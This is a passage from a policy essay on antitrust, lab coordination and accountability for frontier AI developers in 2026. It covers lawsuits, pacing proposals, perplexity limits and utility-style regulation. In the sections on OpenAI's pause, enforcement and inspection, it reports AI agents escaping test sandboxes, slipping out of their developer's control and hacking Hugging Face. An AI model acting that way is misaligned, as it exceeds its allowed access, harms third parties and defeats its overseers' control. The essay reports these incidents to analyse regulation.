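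The plaintiffs argue from the order of events that the labs knew coordination was legally risky and went ahead anyway. Amodei wrote that some coordination would need a waiver, and the plaintiffs point out that none exists. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

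The plaintiffs allege harm to quality. Subscribers pay for a service that keeps improving, so if the labs agree to improve it more slowly, each subscription is worth less than it would be if they competed. Someone might still pay $20 a month but have to wait until spring for a model they would otherwise have had at Christmas. This is ordinary antitrust reasoning, but the damages would be hard to calculate because a court would have to put a value on models that nobody has built. The plaintiffs also want an injunction, which would not require that calculation.

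The plaintiffs have a harder time showing that the labs had an agreement. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed a general idea without specifying how much slower anyone would go or what would happen to a lab that cheated. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more because it shows that the companies were in contact, but they may have discussed testing or security, which labs can often do lawfully. The plaintiffs would probably need evidence of what the companies promised one another in those weeks.

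According to Stan, the complaint does not allege that the labs invented their safety concerns. This sets it apart from most accusations of regulatory capture. The plaintiffs can accept that Amodei fears AI and still argue that he is not allowed to agree with his competitors on how fast to develop it. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, himself told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if companies controlled safety through "private self-serving agreements".

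The suit leaves the labs other ways to slow down. Fortune reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Because the suit challenges an agreement, each lab also remains free to slow down alone. OpenAI did so later in September, when it paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped a test environment.

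But the complaint also uses Amodei's discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the risk. If courts accepted that reasoning, a careful lab might avoid raising antitrust questions in public, and outsiders would learn less about the labs' plans. No ruling in the case had been widely reported by early December.

### Why officials refused

On social media, President Trump rejected the labs' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". FTC chairman Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both new safety rules and permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

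A lab that fears a race might prefer a law and still want permission to coordinate until Congress passes one, so wanting both is not inconsistent in itself. Ferguson's suspicion is more reasonable as a point about incentives, because regulation can keep newcomers out while an exemption lets existing firms stop competing with one another. Having both would protect the labs more than having either alone.

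The administration later called the labs' request "moat-digging"; in business, a moat is anything that keeps competitors away. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. It would cover the agreements he wanted, but officials would also have to trust the companies with far more.

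Sacks answered that the labs could slow down, but without legal protection. This would suit a lab that had found a danger in its own model and wanted to stop, but it does little about the labs' stated fear of slowing down while the others carry on.

On September 29 the White House brought six AI firms together, and they and Trump signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

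The accord lets each company improve its own controls without limiting what it sells, so it avoids most of the antitrust problem but does not solve the collective action problem. The administration suspected the labs of using safety to protect themselves from competition, yet it chose to rely on the companies' own boards for safety.

### The exemption in the defence bill

Some senators had been more receptive. Before Amodei published his essay, they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in that year's defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The effort apparently involved Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, who also introduced the July bill on safety agreements, so the idea had at least some support in the president's party.

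Congress treats the annual defence bill as one it must pass, which makes it a convenient place to attach measures that might fail alone. It is an awkward place for an antitrust exemption because members who disliked the exemption would have to weigh it against the whole defence budget, and the public would hear little about it. An antimonopolist who could accept a narrow exemption in principle might still object to passing one this way.

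### The antimonopoly reply

Critics outside government disagreed with the labs for different reasons from Trump's. Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he called a race between a handful of unrestrained technology companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he did not want the industry to regulate itself.

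Karpf was willing to assume that Amodei's fears were genuine. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he argued that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest are not and cannot be aligned, and observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. The sale is evidence that investors' expectations were about to become another source of pressure on Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about Amodei's beliefs, since a company may need money for safety work too.

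Karpf also criticised the precedent Amodei had cited for outside evaluators, the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He replied that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks. An evaluator invited in by a lab can discover a broken promise but has no comparable power to make the lab keep it. Evaluators could still be useful if they were free to publish their findings, but their access would depend on the company's continued goodwill.

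In Washington Monthly in October, Hanley and Rao rejected the exemption but proposed a way to structure safety talks between rival labs "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They therefore regard private talks as a substitute for public regulation only while the government is unwilling to provide it. Talks with the right structure could let engineers share warnings without letting executives set the pace of the market.

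Their position still leaves the difficult case in which the talks convince every lab that the next round of training is too dangerous. Without an exemption or a law, each lab would have to decide alone whether to go ahead, and the most reckless one would face the least competition. An antimonopolist who rejects the exemption has to hope that the government would act in time, or accept that the labs might not stop.

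### Where independent safety groups stood

Safety groups outside the labs welcomed the warnings but did not all support the labs' remedy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. David Krueger, founder of the nonprofit Evitable, said it would be "insane" to hand control to a self-improving system that wasn't clearly aligned. Both treated the labs' fears as evidence of danger, which people can do without trusting the labs to address it.

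Encode came closest to the labs' position on an exemption by supporting the bill from Schiff and Banks. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted federal safety standards, and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence. A voluntary slowdown would satisfy neither demand, because a lab could abandon it.

The charge that safety advocates are helping to protect a cartel has some force against a group that supports an antitrust exemption, but very little against groups that want a law the companies can't change. According to the theory of race dynamics, a voluntary agreement is most likely to fail when one lab thinks it is close to winning, which gives these groups their own reason to prefer a law.

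### Amodei turns to legislation

By November 30 Amodei was asking for binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to pace the frontier. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei listed other steps it had taken towards following the framework voluntarily. He also revealed a delay in training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

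This plan addresses some of the earlier objections. Labs that slow down because a law requires it are not conspiring, and a legal duty to admit evaluators could carry the penalties that Karpf thought were missing. The plan does not address the fear of regulatory capture, since Anthropic would still help design rules for its competitors.

Amodei still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop AI development. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view without really arguing for it. The disagreement affects policy because someone who doubts that any company can build superintelligence safely has little reason to settle for slowing development instead of stopping it.

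The essay also contains an argument for having several labs. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices spread through competition for staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this.

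That mechanism needs rivals, since a job candidate who dislikes a monopolist's safety practices has nowhere else to build frontier models. It also gives Anthropic a safety reason to stay ahead, because Amodei thinks the leader has the most influence. He admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He therefore thinks labs should keep competing over safety and talent while a common rule limits how fast they can improve their models. This is more coherent than asking for less competition in general, but his account of how well the race works comes from Anthropic, which claims to be winning it.

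### OpenAI's capability limits

The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and labs would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

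Like a fixed cap on training, these limits would let followers catch up while the leader was still proving that its safeguards were good enough. There would be more developers at the frontier for a while, which antimonopolists might like. But if the leading labs judged one another's safeguards, they could hold back a newcomer that threatened them all. Unless a law required the agreement, its definite limits would also make it much better evidence for the plaintiffs in *Buist* than an exchange of essays.

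The labs would need a way to tell when a model had reached a limit. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A tester calculates it from the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, and a lower score means better prediction. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. If it gave one correct word a probability of one in two and another one in eight, its perplexity over the two would be the geometric mean of 2 and 8, which is 4. A limit would set the lowest perplexity that a lab's models would be allowed to reach on an agreed collection of text.

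Perplexity suits this purpose in some ways because testers can calculate it without writing new exams each time models improve. It also doesn't depend on how many chips a lab used, so a lab could not use better algorithms to build a more capable model while staying under the limit, as it can with a compute threshold.

On December 4 Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he objected to using perplexity as the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a lab could make its model worse at predicting the kind of text in the test without making it worse at hacking. He also expected the limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to solve problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so labs could comply while continuing to race.

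Kaplan's objections seem right for a limit that relied on perplexity alone. A combination of measures would be harder to game, but choosing it would also be a commercial decision. A lab that gets most of its progress from reinforcement learning would gain from a combination that ignores reinforcement learning, while a lab with an advantage in pre-training would gain from one that gives reinforcement learning more weight. If the companies choose the measures themselves, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they have picked the best measures of danger or the ones that restrict their own models least.

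## Accountability instead of market structure

A lab that chooses its own measure of danger is marking its own exam, and adding more labs would only add more self-marked exams. Some people therefore care less about how many developers there are than about whether anyone can make them answer for what they do. This is the main attempt to reconcile anti-monopoly politics with policies that favour few frontier developers. The argument runs as follows:

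1. Monopoly is objectionable because it lets private companies wield power without answering for it.
2. The law can make a few companies answer without creating more companies.
3. A person can therefore oppose Big Tech's power and still accept a small number of developers.

A company is accountable when others can inspect, correct and punish it. Publishing a safety report makes a lab more open, but the lab isn't accountable if nothing happens when the report is bad.

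### Who defends the argument

Safety groups and antimonopoly scholars have each defended parts of this argument, mostly without drawing the conclusion. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for independent overseers of highly autonomous systems to have "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override". Its 33 principles also include criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms. But the declaration also says that AI monopolies must be avoided, so it doesn't endorse settling for a few well-supervised companies. Amodei came closer to that position when he called the choice between regulation and wide distribution a false one.

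In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) expect rules set in advance to work better on AI than antitrust cases brought after the harm. The opinion article *It's Time for the Government to Regulate AI. Here's How* recommends many of the same tools and adds that "Regulation can also include licensing requirements that ensure safety".

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson wants governments to regulate AI companies jointly as "transnational utilities". *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* (Bryson, 2026) proposes treaties that would share out some of the companies' wealth but also adequately protect and reward the companies. She apparently expects them to stay large.

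Narechania and Sitaraman would regulate the concentrated layers of the industry mainly so that more firms can compete in the layers above. They tolerate a few dominant firms where the technology makes them hard to avoid, but they don't recommend policies that create them. A safety advocate can use their regulatory tools but can't cite Narechania and Sitaraman as supporting fewer labs.

### What utility rules would require of a lab

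The tools come from the law that governs railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers. One is structural separation, which bars a company from certain related businesses. Under the Hepburn Act of 1906, American railways couldn't carry goods from companies they partly owned, so they had no reason to favour their own coal over a rival's.

Narechania and Sitaraman would use separation chiefly to split cloud computing from the layers above it. Google would have to separate its cloud business from Google DeepMind. A strict rule would also require Microsoft to sell its stake in OpenAI, which Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* puts at about 27%, worth $135 billion. Separation is fairly easy to enforce, because a regulator only has to check which businesses a company is in. But cloud companies pay for much of frontier AI development.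 Cutting those ties would make labs like OpenAI and Anthropic more independent, but fewer of them might be able to afford to develop the next model.

Nondiscrimination rules let a company stay in several businesses but require it to treat all customers alike, usually by charging published prices. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that such rules could cover the models themselves. A lab could then no longer turn customers away for building a rival model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

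These rules conflict with safety policy more than the others do, since safety advocates want labs to refuse some requests and vet some customers. Electricity suppliers have a workable compromise, in which they can refuse to connect a building because its wiring is dangerous, but not because it belongs to a competitor. A lab could similarly refuse a request because of its content, but not because of who sent it. Someone would have to check the lab's reasons for refusing, though, and Narechania and Sitaraman admit that this is harder than enforcing a separation. A start-up may be afraid to report the company whose model it depends on.

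Some utilities also face rate regulation, in which officials set prices that cover a company's costs plus a reasonable return on its investment. If a lab had invested $100 billion and officials allowed a 10% return, it could make at most $10 billion a year in profit. This might slow the race, because labs in Gan's model speed up to win a commercial prize, and a smaller prize should give them less reason to hurry.

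Goldstein and Salib object that antimonopoly interventions in AI could raise prices and lower quality in the long run, because companies innovate partly in the hope of gaining market power. A safety advocate might accept slower innovation, but overinvestment is a more awkward problem. In 1962, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described how a company that earns a fixed return on whatever it invests has a reason to invest too much. A lab with a guaranteed 10% return on every chip would buy more chips, which is the opposite of what supporters of compute governance want.

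Interoperability rules make it easier to change supplier. Telephone companies have to connect calls to one another's customers and let people keep their numbers when they switch. For AI labs, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common software interface, so that an app built on an OpenAI model could send its queries to a Google model instead. This would do little harm to safety. It might even help, because officials could suspend a dangerous model more readily if its customers could switch to another.

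A public option is a government service that competes with private ones, so unlike public ownership of a single joint project, it leaves the private labs in business. Narechania and Sitaraman want a publicly run cloud, like the supercomputer that Japan was building for AI companies when they wrote. They warn that a programme that only bought computing time from Amazon, Microsoft and Google would strengthen those three companies. They also suggest cooperatives. A cooperative lab would belong to its users, who would elect the board, whereas at Anthropic seven founders control half the votes.

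### How outsiders can hold a lab to account

Utility rules mostly concern how a company treats its customers. They do little for other people the company's products harm, such as patients at a hospital that an AI agent hacks. The table lists other measures that safety advocates and legislators have proposed to address such harms, with one weakness of each.

| Measure | What it lets outsiders do | Main weakness |
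|---|---|---|
| Liability | Make the lab pay for harm | The harm comes first |
| Audits | Check the lab's safety work | The lab usually hires the auditor |
| Incident reporting | Learn about accidents and near misses | The law may define "incident" too narrowly |
| Whistleblower protection | Hear from employees | A dismissed employee may have few other labs to work for |
| Power to block a release | Stop a dangerous model | Officials may misuse the power or be afraid to use it |

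Liability has attracted the most proposals. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would let people sue developers for defective design or for failing to warn of a danger, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Liability would sometimes be strict, meaning that the developer pays even if it was careful. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) examines how to assign responsibility for AI agents that act on their own, and considers combining several approaches. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called for criminal as well as civil liability in autumn 2026.

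The Great American AI Act, the federal draft from June 2026, combines most of the other measures. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), large developers would have to follow published safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Each would also hire a government-licensed organisation to keep assessing whether the developer was controlling the worst dangers. Companies could not retaliate against employees who exposed wrongdoing. The federal government and the states would share enforcement, so that Washington would not be "a single point of failure".

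The draft doesn't include a power to block releases, but Senate negotiators were discussing one by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would make companies design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government stop certain unsafe models. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

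### Whether enforcement bites

The clearest American test of this approach is a lawsuit in San Francisco, where California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. He alleges that the company endangered and misled the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants money and a court order to stop the risky conduct.

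He is relying on laws that apply to any business. A public nuisance is a harm to the whole community, such as a factory filling a town with smoke. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not cover the breach because developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Reports go to a state office within 15 days and need not be made public.

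Europe's AI Act may have a similar gap. The Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the rules on the most capable models since August 2026, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Among other things, it asked whether the companies' models run in environments they can't break out of. But the Act exempts research, and some lawyers think the exemption covers testing.

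By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations but had not opened them. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's yearly sales. That would be about $2.1 billion for OpenAI, on a run rate of $70 billion, and $2.4 billion for Anthropic, on a run rate of $81 billion. Each fine equals only 11 days of sales. A lab that expected to gain more than that by skipping a month of tests could decide to accept the fine, especially if it thought it might not be caught. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, which should worry a lab more.

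The third test is the draft CLAIM Act, a liability bill that Trahan put forward in October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Hugging Face is one such third party, because it was not using the models that attacked it and had no contract about them to enforce. The bill is not yet law, but its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress and began preparing bills on testing and liability (*Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, EconoTimes, 2026).

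So far, nobody has punished a frontier lab for losing control of a model. AI-specific laws have been weakest on testing inside the labs, where safety advocates expect the worst accidents to start. Pressure short of punishment may have had more effect. In August, attorneys general from several states sent OpenAI a letter about the breach, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published. The same month, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to the Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, so it also had investors to reassure.

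### Rich companies and poor regulators

The argument assumes that the law will go on restraining a few companies that have the money to change it. Sitaraman doubts this because powerful firms regularly try to influence policymakers and may prevent the public from getting the regulation it wants. The companies also have far more money than the federal centre that tests AI models. The Great American AI Act would raise the centre's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year, and Anthropic takes in $100 million in about 11 hours.

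Critics who allege regulatory capture usually object to strict rules that keep rivals out, but companies can also lobby for loose rules. In October 2026, Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), would let officials act against an advanced model only when it posed an imminent, catastrophic risk. Anthropic had a fair reason to want limits on the government after the June shutdown of its models, but it was still a regulated company proposing how much power its regulator should have.

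Ten labs would still lobby, although rivals with different interests would at least contradict one another in front of legislators. Several enforcers may be a better protection, because a company that has captured one agency still has to deal with the states and Brussels. In September 2026 the White House settled for a voluntary accord with the labs, and two months later California sued one of them. The Senate negotiators' bill would weaken this protection by overriding state AI laws. The Great American AI Act would also override state laws on model development for three years, but it would preserve the common law and laws that apply to all businesses, so a case like Bonta's could probably go ahead.

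### When a company is too important to punish

West Hawaii Today's *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario* (2024) warned that businesses and government services were adopting AI so quickly that the public would suffer if a lab failed. A regulator could still fine a lab in that position, but might not be able to ban its model. If every hospital in a country used one model, the official who switched it off would be responsible for what happened there.

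The US government could drop Anthropic as a supplier because it had others, and when it took Fable 5 offline, customers could turn to other companies' models. The claim that law can discipline companies without increasing their number is therefore only partly true, because the harshest penalties work only if customers have a substitute. That is a reason to want at least two or three capable labs, though not necessarily ten. Punishing individuals can help where punishing a company would hurt the public, because a court can imprison an executive without interrupting anyone's service. Criminal liability of the kind in the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* would therefore matter most in a market with one supplier.

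### Losing the means of comparison

Regulators learn what is possible by comparing companies. A city with only one rubbish collector, for example, can't easily tell whether it is paying too much. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a 1977 study that found Minneapolis's public rubbish collection became more efficient after the city introduced private competitors.

The same applies to safety. OpenAI complained that Bonta's suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. A court can test that defence by asking whether other labs had better safeguards. If OpenAI were the only lab, the court would have no industry practice to compare it with, and OpenAI's own experts would know best what it could have done. The Future of Life Institute's safety index, which KQED describes, rates nine companies against one another. It recently found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had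 all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. That finding also shows a limit of comparison, because regulators learn little about good practice from companies that are all getting worse.

Fewer labs are easier to inspect. A regulator with 100 inspectors could put 50 in each of two labs but only 10 in each of ten. Close inspection matters in this industry, since OpenAI itself didn't notice its agents' hacking spree until well after Hugging Face had contained it, and no outsider who visited twice a year would have noticed either. But inspectors also depend on tips from staff, and researchers who expose their employer take a bigger risk if only one other company could hire them, so whistleblower protection has to be stronger when there are fewer labs.

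### The old AT&T

The United States tried something like this arrangement with AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system for much of the twentieth century. From 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversaw its long-distance service, and state commissions set most local rates. AT&T kept its monopoly in return for serving the public on terms that officials approved. By 1980 more than 90% of American households had a telephone. The law held AT&T accountable for coverage and price, which officials could measure.

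It did worse at protecting things that people couldn't yet buy. AT&T forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its telephones, including the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that clipped on to the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. By 1955 the FCC had worked with AT&T for two decades and had come to see the cup as a threat to the telephone network. It sided with AT&T that year, and a federal court overruled it in 1956.

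AT&T also had support inside the government. In 1981, with the case to break up the company already in court, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop it because the armed forces relied on AT&T's network. The department continued, and the break-up took effect in 1984, about ten years after the suit began. The government was able to punish even a company this important, but an AI lab could release dozens of models in ten years.

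Whether the comparison favours accountability in AI depends on how fast the thing being regulated changes. Telephone service changed slowly enough for officials to learn from their mistakes. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the basic structure of the AI industry is also stable, even though products improve quickly. They are probably right about cloud ownership and chipmaking, so utility rules could work there. But the dangers a safety regulator looks for change with each model, and regulators might not have decades to correct their mistakes about the worst ones.

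### Two supervised labs or ten unsupervised ones

Imagine one market with two strictly supervised labs and another with ten unsupervised labs. Suppose an unsupervised lab has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, strict supervision cuts this to 1%, and the risks are independent. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year for these two markets, and for the two that the comparison leaves out, which have two unsupervised labs and ten strictly supervised labs.

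| | Two labs | Ten labs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2% | 10% |
| Unsupervised | 10% | 40% |

Two supervised labs are far safer than ten unsupervised ones, but the comparison changes both the supervision and the number of labs. On these figures, supervising all ten labs reduces the danger about as much as closing eight of them. Someone who cares about accountability and not about the number of labs should be content with ten supervised labs, apart from the difficulty of inspecting them all. If the same inspectors could only reduce the risk from each of ten labs to 2%, the total risk would be 18%, and the number of labs would still give a safety advocate a reason to prefer two.

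The ranking is less clear for power. In the market with two labs, whoever controls the supervisor can decide who uses frontier AI. A government that wanted to silence its critics would need to pressure only two companies, both already used to obeying it. With ten unsupervised labs, a journalist or a terrorist refused by one lab can try the other nine. A follower of Theodore Roosevelt would choose the two labs if voters and courts could control the supervisor. A Jeffersonian would be unhappy with both markets, since the ten unsupervised labs might soon merge or leave one winner. They would ask for ten labs with several supervisors.

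### Which antimonopoly aims remain

The argument answers the charge of contradiction, because a person can consistently object to power that nobody can check and accept a few labs that courts, inspectors and legislators can check. But this defence depends on how well those checks work. In December 2026 the United States had no federal law of this kind for frontier AI, and nobody had won a case against a lab over a runaway model. An advocate who supports rules that would reduce the number of labs now, and trusts Congress to add accountability later, gives up the restraint of competition before securing accountability.

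Even perfect supervision would leave many antimonopoly goals unmet. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that concentration enriches a small number of executives and shareholders, and a lab can pass every audit while making its founders richer than anyone in history, with money they can then spend on politics. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* lists damage to journalism and job losses among the likely harms of concentrated AI, and an inspector who tests whether models can help with biological weapons would not look for either.

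Antimonopolists also want competitors to be able to displace dominant companies. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for open technology markets, argues that AI could have displaced today's gatekeepers, much as the move to mobile phones nearly displaced Facebook before it bought Instagram. Good regulation can make a gatekeeper behave better without ending its dominance. The FCC regulated AT&T for half a century, but Americans couldn't choose another telephone company until the government let competitors in.
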